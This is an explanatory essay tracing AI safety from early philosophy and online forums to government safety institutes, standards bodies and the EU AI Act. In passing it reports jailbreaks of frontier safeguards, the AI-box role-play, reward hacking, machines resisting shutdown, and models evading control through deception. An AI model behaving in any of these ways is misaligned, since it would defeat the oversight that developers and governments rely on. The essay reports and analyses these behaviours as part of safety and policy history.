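# How AI safety became the business of government: research institutes, standards and compliance

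## What research, standards and compliance each mean for AI safety

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems through accident, misuse or loss of human control. For most of its history, the people working on it were philosophers, members of online forums and staff at a few charities. Governments took it up in earnest in 2023, when the United Kingdom and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute and the European Union (EU) was close to finishing its AI Act, a law that places duties on companies that develop or sell AI systems. By late 2026, civil servants were testing advanced models before release, committees were drafting methods for such tests, and EU officials could demand documents from developers.

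One could describe this change as government turning AI safety into compliance. Whether that is accurate depends on what "research", "standards" and "compliance" mean, and people often use these words loosely.

### The basic terms

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. It is only one part of safety, since a model that does what its user wants is still dangerous if the user wants a weapon. Governments recognised both problems in the Bletchley Declaration, which they signed at a UK summit in November 2023. The declaration includes intentional misuse alongside "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" (quoted in Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*).

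A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so the set of frontier models changes with every major release. This relative definition suits research teams, which can test whatever is newest, but is awkward for legislators, who have to tell companies in advance whether a duty applies to them.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, such as writing working attack code; what it tends to do, such as deceiving the person supervising it; or how well its safeguards hold. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, set out four areas for early evaluations: skills useful to both attackers and legitimate scientists, effects on society such as biased outputs, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. An evaluation by an outside body before a model's public release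 is usually called pre-deployment testing.

A standard is a written, repeatable rule or method that a recognised body has agreed on. It is voluntary unless a law refers to it. Compliance means meeting a stated duty and showing evidence of this to an authority or auditor entitled to judge it. A developer that voluntarily lets a government institute test its model is cooperating rather than complying, however demanding the tests are, because it has no duty to allow them.

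### Three kinds of public body

A research institute can publish its findings, brief ministers and try to persuade developers, but it cannot make anyone act. A standards body develops agreed methods, and its influence depends on how many organisations adopt them. A regulator can make binding decisions, such as ordering a company to hand over information, change a product or pay a fine.

The UK's AI Security Institute is a research institute. It was founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025. The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. It carries out testing and drafts guidelines but has no regulatory powers. The European Commission's AI Office is a regulator that supervises the providers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act.

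Britain's AI Security Institute has much more funding than its US counterpart. It reports funding of £66 million a financial year and more than 100 technical staff. The US institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. The US institute has changed its name twice and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

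The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote from the start that the country's institute "is not a regulator" and would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model. In September 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic, a leading US developer, had withheld its latest model from the institute. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, the government replied that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic and had tested rival developer OpenAI's most powerful model the week before. The government's reply did not mention any order to Anthropic, and the institute had no power to issue one.

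Araujo and colleagues nevertheless regard the lack of regulatory power as useful. They say it spared the first institutes much bureaucracy and political friction, which helped them move quickly and attract specialists. They also suggest that companies have a reason to volunteer for testing, because governments may turn to stronger enforcement if they refuse. If so, companies agree to testing partly because governments could compel it, and a government that rules out legislation weakens its own institute.

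The work of the three kinds of body overlaps. The AI Office has a unit for AI safety and counts evaluations among its core activities. The UK institute is moving towards standards. After a parliamentary hearing on 30 November 2026, the Prime Minister's office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that the institute would publish details of new international standards for the G20 countries to discuss.

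### One worry in four forms

The differences are easier to see in an example. Suppose an AI model could help someone with no scientific training make a pathogen, an organism that causes disease.

At first this is an open research question, and a poorly specified one. A model that recites textbook biology has not made anyone more dangerous if the textbook is in the library. What matters is the difference that the model makes, which researchers call uplift:

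uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without it)

Even an exact figure for uplift would not be enough to determine the added harm, which is roughly the number of people who try, multiplied by the uplift and by the average damage from a success. The number who try may itself rise if a model makes the attempt look feasible. Researchers at this stage can study any part of the problem, including attackers' motives and the steps at which novices usually fail, and they may conclude that the original question was the wrong one. But no release decision depends on their answer, and experts can disagree for years without having to settle the matter.

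The second form is a test with a score. The cheapest version is an exam in laboratory biology that compares the model's marks with those of experts. A more realistic version gives laboratory tasks to two groups of novices, only one of which may use the model, and compares how many succeed. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, reports that in two years of testing by the UK institute, AI systems outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been beyond them. The finding about non-experts is much more directly relevant to the worry.

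A model may also contain the relevant knowledge but refuse to share it, so safeguards need to be tested separately. The institute's testers needed minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, in one generation of models and several hours in the next. This is a roughly 40-fold improvement, although the testers could still get past every system's safeguards in some way.

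A score makes it possible to compare models, follow a trend and surprise a sceptic, but it reflects only what the test covers. It leaves out how many people would try to cause harm and how much damage they would do, and a responsible experiment has to use harmless materials in place of the real organism. A high score demonstrates an ability, while a low one may only mean that the testers failed to draw the ability out. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology acknowledged this difficulty in 2023 and said that the institute would not aim to designate any system as safe. It also argued that only governments can run tests that touch on national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. This is a good argument for a public institute, but it also means that outsiders cannot check some of the most relevant results.

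The third form is a written standard for running the test. Without one, two laboratories can run what they both call a novice study and get different results. They might differ in whether they recruit biology students or office workers, whether the comparison group can use a search engine, whether the model's safeguards are switched off, and whether testers have a day or a month to get the best out of the model. Once a standards body settles these choices, a third party can repeat the test and a careless developer has a minimum to meet. In 2023, the UK government complained that developers' own safety research followed no common standard of quality.

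Standards take time to develop because standards bodies have to hear from many parties before they agree on anything. They may also standardise whatever is easiest to write down. Araujo and colleagues quote a 2024 NIST plan whose drafters thought that some methods might need further work before they are standardised, such as adversarial testing and measuring effects on people in realistic settings. Those methods include laboratory trials with novices but not multiple-choice exams, so a committee under pressure to publish could end up with a sound standard for the exam, which is the less informative test. Standards are also normally public, and a fully public test of dangerous biology would help both attackers and any developer who wanted to train a model to pass it.

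In the United States this work is still at an early stage. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* describes six task groups in a consortium of outside organisations that NIST convenes. One will prepare early drafts of testing standards for the private sector, which leads the formal process. Another will share emerging approaches to evaluation in chemical and biological security, a step that comes before agreeing on a single approach.

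The fourth form is a legal duty to run the test and report the result. Araujo and colleagues list obligations under the AI Act that include running state-of-the-art model evaluations, assessing and mitigating risks, and reporting serious incidents. This is a considerable gain because a developer can no longer decline the test, and the result reaches an authority that can act on it.

The drawback of compliance is that it changes what a developer has to show. A scientist wants to know whether a model would help a novice cause harm, while a compliance officer has to show that the company ran an acceptable evaluation and filed the report. A good evaluation largely serves both purposes, but a poor one lets a company meet its legal duty in full while selling a dangerous model. The company also has little commercial reason to look harder than the law requires. The phrase "state of the art" offers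 some protection because it ties the duty to the best current methods instead of one fixed test. But the regulator then needs staff who know those methods, and they come from research.

These four forms do not have to arrive in order. EU legislators created a duty to evaluate models before standards bodies had agreed how to do it, and left the details for a transition period. Such a duty also does not settle the underlying scientific question. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes a November 2026 letter in which the UK institute told the Prime Minister that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

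### The thesis and its parts

The thesis that government turned safety into compliance means that public bodies took over an unsolved research problem and replaced it with duties that a company can meet by producing the right documents. It combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others.

One claim is that the bodies' work shifted from finding things out towards writing rules and checking whether companies follow them. Their mandates, budgets, staffing and publications are all relevant evidence. The claim cannot apply to the AI Office, which was a regulator from the beginning, so it has to be about the UK and US institutes. The UK founding document complicates it somewhat, because ministers wanted to move the discussion from the speculative and philosophical towards the scientific and empirical. In the terms of the pathogen example, that is a move from open question to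 test. An institute that moves from philosophy to measurement has not thereby taken up compliance. The AI Security Institute still describes itself as a research organisation and lists alignment among its research areas.

Another claim is that the meaning of "safety" narrowed, which can be checked against what each body includes in its scope and what it drops. The UK institute's original remit covered psychological harm, discrimination and effects on democracy. When the government renamed it in February 2025, the stated focus was on risks with security implications. ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*, a notice from an industry body, gives chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples. NIST removed the word "safety" from the name of its consortium in May 2026, a change that FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and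 call for members* connects to a wider shift under President Trump. Yet one of the consortium's six groups still works on bias, so names are weak evidence by themselves. The treatment of bias and loss of control is better evidence than the treatment of pathogens, which have remained a concern through every renaming. A narrower scope also doesn't necessarily make an institute more bureaucratic, since it could drop half its topics and research the rest more deeply.

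The claim that research suffered is the hardest to test, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened if governments had stayed out. Counting grants or staff can show that research continues, but not that it addresses the right problems. The claim would be stronger if specialists gave up open questions to run routine tests or fill in reports, and weaker if legal duties created new funding for better tests or gave scientists access to models that companies would otherwise have kept to themselves. The effect may also be uneven, since duties could take up the time of safety researchers inside companies, who have to supply the evidence, while researchers outside them benefit from public money, such as the more than £15 million in grants that the UK institute has available.

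## From online forums and philosophy to government advice, 2000 to 2023

The first people to work on AI safety had little money and no official standing, and they mostly met online. In the 1990s a mailing list called the Extropians brought together people who hoped that technology would radically extend human life and abilities. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, its members included Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, two Swedes who later worked together at Oxford. Another member, the self-taught American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. At first he wanted to build a superintelligent machine as soon as possible. Within a few years he decided that such a machine would probably be dangerous unless somebody first worked out how to make it care about people, and the institute took up that task.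 It changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

### The original problem

The early argument started from the idea that intelligence, meaning skill at reaching goals, does not guarantee good goals. A very capable machine could therefore pursue almost any objective, which Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis. Almost any objective is easier to reach with more money and computing power, and harder to reach if somebody switches the machine off. So even a machine with a harmless-sounding goal would have reason to acquire resources and resist interference, a tendency called instrumental convergence. In 2003, Bostrom illustrated this with a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips, and which ended up turning everything within reach, including people, into paperclips. If such a machine could also improve its own design, it might become unmanageable before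 anyone could correct it, so researchers had to solve the control problem in advance.

Eric Drexler, an engineer who worked alongside Bostrom, did not accept this circle's picture of a single goal-seeking machine. He argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that many useful tasks don't need an agent with its own goals, and that companies were more likely to build a collection of separate AI services.

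Bostrom also had an argument for working on the problem even if disaster was unlikely. In a 2013 paper he put the number of future lives at stake in human extinction at 10¹⁶ or more, and considered a cut in the risk of one millionth of one percentage point:

10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

On these assumptions, reducing the risk by one in a hundred million is worth 100 million lives, far more than almost any ordinary charity could save. But nobody can measure such a small change in the probability of something that has never happened.

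This made it hard to tell good work from bad. There was no dangerous machine to test ideas on, so people judged an argument by whether other members of the community could find a flaw in it. In 2002 Yudkowsky played an imprisoned AI in a text chat while another person played its guard. He persuaded two guards in a row to let him out, then declined to publish the conversations. Readers who trusted him took this as evidence that containment would fail, but other readers could not check how he had persuaded the guards.

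In 2005, Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford to study these questions, with money from the IT entrepreneur James Martin. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that in its early years it had only three salaried researchers besides the director, and that they sometimes worked on less relevant topics to bring in funding. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the philosophy faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Bostrom kept a running score of the institute's success on a whiteboard but never explained how he calculated it.

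LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky launched in 2009, grew partly out of FHI's group blog, Overcoming Bias. Users voted posts and comments up or down, which gave writers fast, well-informed criticism, though from readers who already shared most of their premises. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how AI safety researchers, by building their own intellectual ecosystem, escaped academia's drawbacks but perhaps also lost some of its strengths.

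Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) took the argument to a much larger audience. The book had begun in 2009 as a chapter of another book on existential risks, meaning those that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised *Superintelligence*, and Sam Altman, who later ran OpenAI, called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. Funding followed in 2015, when FHI researchers won $1.8 million in the first grant round of the Future of Life Institute, a US charity.

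### A version for engineers

Many machine-learning researchers remained unconvinced. They made progress by running experiments, and they couldn't test a philosophical argument about a future machine that way. Sandberg says that FHI members began publishing at AI conferences partly because practitioners doubted that AI safety involved any real science.

The restatement that caught on was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google or OpenAI. They wrote about accidents, which they defined as harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend, and used a cleaning robot to illustrate five problems:

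- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- **Reward hacking:** a robot that earns its reward for seeing no mess switches off its own camera.
- **Scalable oversight:** its owner cannot check every object that it throws away, so it has to learn from occasional feedback.
- **Safe exploration:** it should try out new mopping techniques, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
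- **Distributional shift:** habits that it learned on a factory floor may be dangerous in an office.

The robot with the disabled camera has the same defect as the paperclip machine, since it does what its designers specified instead of what they wanted. A student can, however, build this robot in simulation, count how often it cheats and test a remedy. Amodei, Olah and colleagues set extreme scenarios aside because they thought such scenarios made the discussion speculative and imprecise. But a remedy that works on a simple robot may fail on a system that can detect when someone is testing it, and the older writers were mainly worried about such systems.

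Some of the resulting work proved commercially valuable. Ough credits Jan Leike, who had spent time at FHI, with helping to create reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. It began as a way to align AI systems with human wishes, and OpenAI later used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT.

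### A version for officials

A technical solution would be of little use if developers ignored it, so FHI also took up governance. The political scientist Allan Dafoe set up its Governance of AI Program in 2017, which became FHI's largest team. In 2021 the program left Oxford to escape the philosophy faculty's rules and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

The topics were closer to a ministry's usual business than the orthogonality thesis was. One FHI paper modelled a race between AI developers and found that a winner-takes-all contest pushes them to put speed ahead of safety precautions. In 2018 Jeffrey Ding published a study of China's AI capabilities, and an FHI workshop led to a widely read report on malicious uses of AI.

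In Washington, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened in 2019 under Jason Matheny, who later served in the Biden White House and then ran the RAND Corporation, a large think tank. CSET's staff studied questions such as how the United States could attract enough AI scientists and engineers.

Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Its main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. The funder has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the uses of time and money that do the most good. The table lists some of its grants. The FHI figures are from Sandberg, and the others are from Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023).

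| Recipient | Amount and year | Use |
|---|---|---|
| FHI | £1.6 million (2017), £13.3 million (2018) | Research, with few conditions |
| OpenAI | $30 million (2017) | AI safety work, according to the funder |
| CSET | $55 million (before its 2019 launch), $42 million (2021) | Technology policy research |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | Nearly $3 million (2022) | First group of policy fellows |
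| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million (2022) | Support for the organisation |
| RAND | $15.5 million (2023) | Research on AI risks and biosecurity |

Funding did not always lead to research. Oxford's philosophy faculty froze hiring at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2020, much of the institute's 2018 grant remained unspent, and it closed in April 2024.

### The dispute over fellowships

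One of the smallest grants, to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, caused the most argument. Remco Zwetsloot, who had worked at CSET, started the institute to bring people with technical knowledge into government. In an interview for The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he explained that fellows train part-time for about ten weeks and then look for a host, such as a Senate office or a think tank. If both sides agree, Horizon funds a placement of one or two years, with a base salary of $105,000 for most fellows. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay people who work in Congress or federal agencies.

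In October 2023, Politico reported that Horizon fellows were working on AI or biosecurity for the three senators working most closely with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, on AI legislation. Another fellow had come directly from OpenAI to work for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted companies to obtain a licence before developing advanced AI. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for Fortune and described the influence as covert, though Politico had found many of the placements on Horizon's own website.

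Some critics thought the fellows would draw attention away from existing harms. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that lawmakers would neglect bias, misinformation and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, added that Congress has a short attention span and might legislate on AI only once.

Others saw a conflict of interest. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and one of Open Philanthropy's senior officers sat on Anthropic's board. Tim Stretton of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight said that fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have an interest.

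Zwetsloot replied that Horizon pursues no policy goals, does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and lets fellows and hosts choose each other. He told the Chronicle that it rejects donors who want particular policy outcomes. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said the funder had taken no active part in selecting, training or placing fellows. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. The offices of Blumenthal and another senator, Martin Heinrich, said the senators made their own decisions. But in a 2022 document that Politico found, Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It added that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

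The two sides also disagreed about who would gain from licensing. Levine argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and leave start-ups alone. Raji and Venkatasubramanian thought that limits on who may build such models would protect the companies that already do. Both could be right about different rules. A duty that applies only above a very high threshold spares small firms, but if every newcomer needs permission to cross that threshold, the firms already above it face less competition. Among the companies, Altman had urged Congress to adopt licensing, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

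Politico's reporting shows who paid and who worked where, but not that any fellow changed a senator's position. A funder can still influence policy without giving instructions if it supplies expertise that is otherwise scarce. Horizon's supporters and critics agreed that Washington was badly short of technical staff, and Zwetsloot hoped that government would eventually make such fellowships unnecessary.

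The argument resurfaced in 2025, this time over limits on exports of advanced chips to China. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and reported that another Moskovitz foundation had given Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. A person close to Horizon told the paper that fellows disagreed about export controls and effective altruism. Some had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. Export controls cost American chipmakers sales, so this episode does not fit well with the idea that the fellows simply served the technology industry.

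### AI ethics and risk management

Raji and Venkatasubramanian came from a separate tradition, usually called AI ethics, that studies the harm existing systems do. Good work in this tradition measured a harm in a named product so that somebody could be made to fix it. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, for example, tested three commercial programs that classify faces by gender and found error rates of up to 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women, compared with at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. When Raji and Buolamwini later repeated the test, all three companies had narrowed the gap.

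Venkatasubramanian co-wrote the White House's non-binding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022). The sociologist Alondra Nelson led the work on it. The blueprint treats AI safety much as regulators treat the safety of cars or medicines, with developers testing a product before release and monitoring it afterwards. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces the competing view to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that machines could outgrow their designers' control. Wiener thought the danger came from the machine's capability, however people chose to use it.

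NIST also worked from ordinary risk management. Congress had asked it for a voluntary framework, and it published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, after more than 240 organisations had commented on drafts. The drafters treated risk as a combination of how likely a harmful event is and how bad its consequences would be. They organised the work of managing it into four functions:

- **Govern:** decide who is responsible for AI risks and set policies for handling them.
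- **Map:** establish where a system will operate and whom it could affect.
- **Measure:** test and track the risks.
- **Manage:** decide which risks to deal with first, and act on them.

Safety was only one of seven characteristics that NIST wanted in a trustworthy system, along with others such as privacy and fairness. The agency advised organisations to stop developing a system that posed catastrophic risks until they could manage those risks, though human extinction was not its starting point. NIST left each organisation to decide how much risk to accept.

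NIST was asking companies to assign responsibilities and keep records before any government had an AI safety institute. These practices came from risk management and auditing, so some of what looks like alignment research turned into paperwork may come from that different tradition. This complicates the thesis that government turned safety into compliance.

### Studies and critiques of the field

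Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined how the AI safety community produces and spreads its ideas in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. Their qualitative study covers four sites: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one community, whose recruitment and research reinforced each other. In their hypothetical example, a student reads *Superintelligence* in a campus group, chooses a career to reduce AI risk, joins a company that builds language models, and reads safety papers on the community's forums in the evening.

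The paper appeared in a critical special issue of the journal First Monday. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, in Tech Policy Press, describes the issue's editors as worried that a small group of industrialists limits what computer scientists can say. Ahmed and colleagues did not study the AI ethics community in depth, so their work cannot show how unusual the safety community is. Economists, for example, also have their own seminars, prizes and career networks. The origin of a belief also does not show whether it is true. But the study does point to a practical problem for officials, who may treat a forecast, a research paper and a think-tank briefing as three independent sources when all three come from people who read the same forum.

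In *AI safety on whose terms?*, a non-empirical article in the journal Science, Lazar and Nelson (2023) observed that large companies were reportedly investing in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from current systems. They argued that the dominant technical agenda was inadequate and called for a "sociotechnical approach". Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that this means considering a technical system's risks within the social systems around it. For a model that screens welfare claims, a purely technical study might test whether the model follows its instructions, while a sociotechnical study would also examine who wrote them and whether rejected claimants can appeal.

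The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* went further and argued that existential risk often drew more attention than the material harms of corporate AI in policy debates in 2023. Others objected to broadening the term "AI safety". Mike Solana, of the investment firm Founders Fund, complained in Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* that people were confusing threats to civilisation with disputes about diversity in AI-generated images.

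*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends a simple definition of AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. This includes work on bias and privacy as well as loss of control. A minister could not use the definition to decide which of these to fund first, which was the real dispute between the two camps.

### Why ministers listened in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Any minister could now try a capable AI system on a phone, whereas the case for AI safety had previously depended on hypothetical machines. ChatGPT made rapid progress in AI much harder to dismiss, although a fluent chatbot is weak evidence of extinction risk. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023.

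Later that month, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Its signatories, who included Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, wanted governments to impose a moratorium if companies did not pause voluntarily. No leading developer paused. Gebru and several other AI ethics researchers replied that the letter dwelt on hypothetical dangers and ignored the harm companies were already doing.

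The British government was still fairly relaxed. Its AI white paper, published a week after the letter, dismissed existential risk as "high impact, low probability". The EU was already negotiating its AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, who had just left Google. Altman, Amodei (by then head of Anthropic) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also signed. The statement contained no policy proposal, so people who disagreed about a pause or licensing could all support it. It also committed the companies to nothing. According to the AI Now Institute, Altman told Congress that regulation was "essential" and 15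 months later was lobbying against a minor safety provision.

When the UK Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, announced an international AI summit in June, policymakers were "in a state of panic", according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023). ChatGPT and the famous signatories explain the timing of ministers' interest better than the funding network alone does, because Open Philanthropy had supported AI policy work for years without causing anything similar.

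The network probably had more effect on whom governments turned to next. They suddenly needed specialists and had few of their own, while GovAI, CSET and similar groups had people who had worked on these questions for years. In October, Politico reported that researchers with ties to effective altruism largely dominated British efforts to regulate advanced AI. In April, Sunak's government had set aside £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, intended largely to build up Britain's own AI capability. By the summer the taskforce was working mainly on safety, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute.

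## The first government institutes, 2023 and 2024

When ministers announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, they wanted it mainly to build up British AI. Its £100 million came on top of £900 million for computing technology, according to the UK Government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. *Ground zero for AI safety* (Perrigo, 2025) begins its account of the UK institute a month later, when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic discussed AI with Rishi Sunak at Downing Street. In June the government made Ian Hogarth chair of the taskforce. Sunak promised that Hogarth would have "authority and agility" in the UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.

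Hogarth's budget was far too small to build rival models. In TIME's *Ian Hogarth*, he pointed out that companies were spending $100 million on a single training run, which was most of what the taskforce had. Google had spent $39.5 billion on research and development in 2022. He thought a government could still contribute to safety research because it was "much less capital-intensive".

Ministers told the UK Parliament that the government had renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September. By then it aimed to build the first team inside any G7 government that could evaluate the risks of frontier models, according to Markson's *New AI Safety Institute seeks to ‘prevent surprise from unexpected advances’*.

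Sunak announced on 26 October that the taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute. He launched it on 2 November, the second day of his international summit at Bletchley Park. According to the UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the United States, Singapore and Google DeepMind had agreed to be partners. Countries at the summit also agreed to commission a report on the state of the science. Yoshua Bengio would chair the report, and the institute would provide the secretariat.

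The institute took over only the taskforce's safety research and evaluations. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) explains that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology kept the work of finding new uses for AI in public services and strengthening British AI capability. Ministers had separated safety from the promotion of AI within seven months of combining them.

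### A start-up inside government

In a post on its first anniversary, the AI Safety Institute called itself a "cutting-edge start-up in government". It wanted to combine the speed of a technology company with a government's expertise in serious risks. To do this, it needed people who had worked on advanced models, and most of them worked at the companies it planned to test.

Jade Leung left OpenAI in October 2023 to become the institute's chief technology officer. TIME's *Jade Leung* reports that she took a big pay cut and wanted people outside the companies to decide how to govern AI. Geoffrey Irving, who became chief scientist, had led teams at both OpenAI and DeepMind. In *Why I joined AISI*, he argues that coordination is important and has too few resources, and he urges other technical people to follow him. Top researchers in industry could earn several million dollars a year, so the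 institute had to attract them with the work.

Ministers also invited companies to lend staff to the institute. Secondments bring in current knowledge of how developers work, but they leave public testers close to the firms whose products they examine. Araujo and colleagues report that critics worried more generally that the first institutes' relations with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality.

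The founding document from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave the institute unusually secure funding. Ministers promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. Araujo and colleagues list the budget as £100 million until 2030, which seems to leave out this annual commitment. The institute would also get priority access to publicly funded supercomputers, including a large new machine in Bristol.

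The mission of the UK's AI Safety Institute was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". This is closer to an intelligence analyst's job than an inspector's, because it sets no rule for companies to follow or break. A year later the institute stressed that its tests were not "government safety certificates".

However, the institute's mandate allowed for some compliance work from the start, as one possible use of its research. Ministers said the tools it might develop included methods for verifying compliance with the regulatory frameworks of the UK or other countries. They also suggested that it could act as a trusted go-between for developers, since competition law and trade secrets limit what they can tell each other.

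### Biden's order and the reporting duty

On 30 October 2023, three days before Sunak launched his institute, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a written instruction to federal agencies. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 100 specific actions in the order for over 50 federal bodies.

President Biden's executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), was published in the Federal Register. Its most forceful provision required the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such risks: making it much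 easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and escaping human control through deception. A model with these abilities counted even if its developer had added safeguards against their use.

The example about deception was close to Bostrom and Yudkowsky's old worry, which now helped determine which companies had to report to the US government.

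It is hard to establish such abilities before a model exists, so the drafters fell back on something that a company can calculate in advance. Until the Secretary set better technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report where these were and how powerful they were. The limit for a cluster was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the threshold for a general model in less than two weeks:

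10²⁶ operations ÷ 10²⁰ operations per second = 10⁶ seconds ≈ 11.6 days

In practice it would take longer, since no cluster runs at its theoretical maximum the whole time. A computing threshold is clear and easy to check, but it measures danger only indirectly. A developer who finds a more efficient way to train can produce a more capable model without crossing the threshold. The drafters allowed for this by telling the Secretary to update the conditions regularly.

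A company above the threshold had to report on three matters:

- its current and planned training runs, and how it protected them against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, and how the company protected them from theft
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and what the company had done to reduce the risks

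Until NIST wrote its guidance on red-teaming, companies had to submit the results of any tests they had already run on certain dangers, including biological weapons, software attacks and self-replication. They did not have to run such tests. A developer could report alarming results and still release the model, because the reporting provision did not let the government stop it.

Biden relied on the legal authority of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. The drafters presented the reports as a way to verify that safe and reliable AI would remain available for defence and critical infrastructure. Using the act spared Biden a vote in Congress, but it also meant that the next president could cancel the reporting duty. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database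 of AI policy documents, now lists the order as defunct.

The United States created a compliance duty for frontier developers before its safety institute had a director. Britain had the larger institute but no equivalent duty.

### Why the US institute went to NIST

Commerce announced the US institute on 1 November 2023, while Secretary Gina Raimondo was at the Bletchley summit with Vice President Kamala Harris. NIST would lead the institute, which would support Commerce's new responsibilities under the order (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023).

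NIST looked like a natural choice. It had published the AI Risk Management Framework in January, and Biden had just given it most of Commerce's technical work on AI safety. Within 270 days it had to produce guidance on generative AI and secure software, begin work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, and write guidelines for red-teaming. Raimondo said the institute would build on NIST's long history of developing standards. The choice was also practical, because Commerce could open an office inside an existing agency without the act of Congress that a new regulator would have needed.

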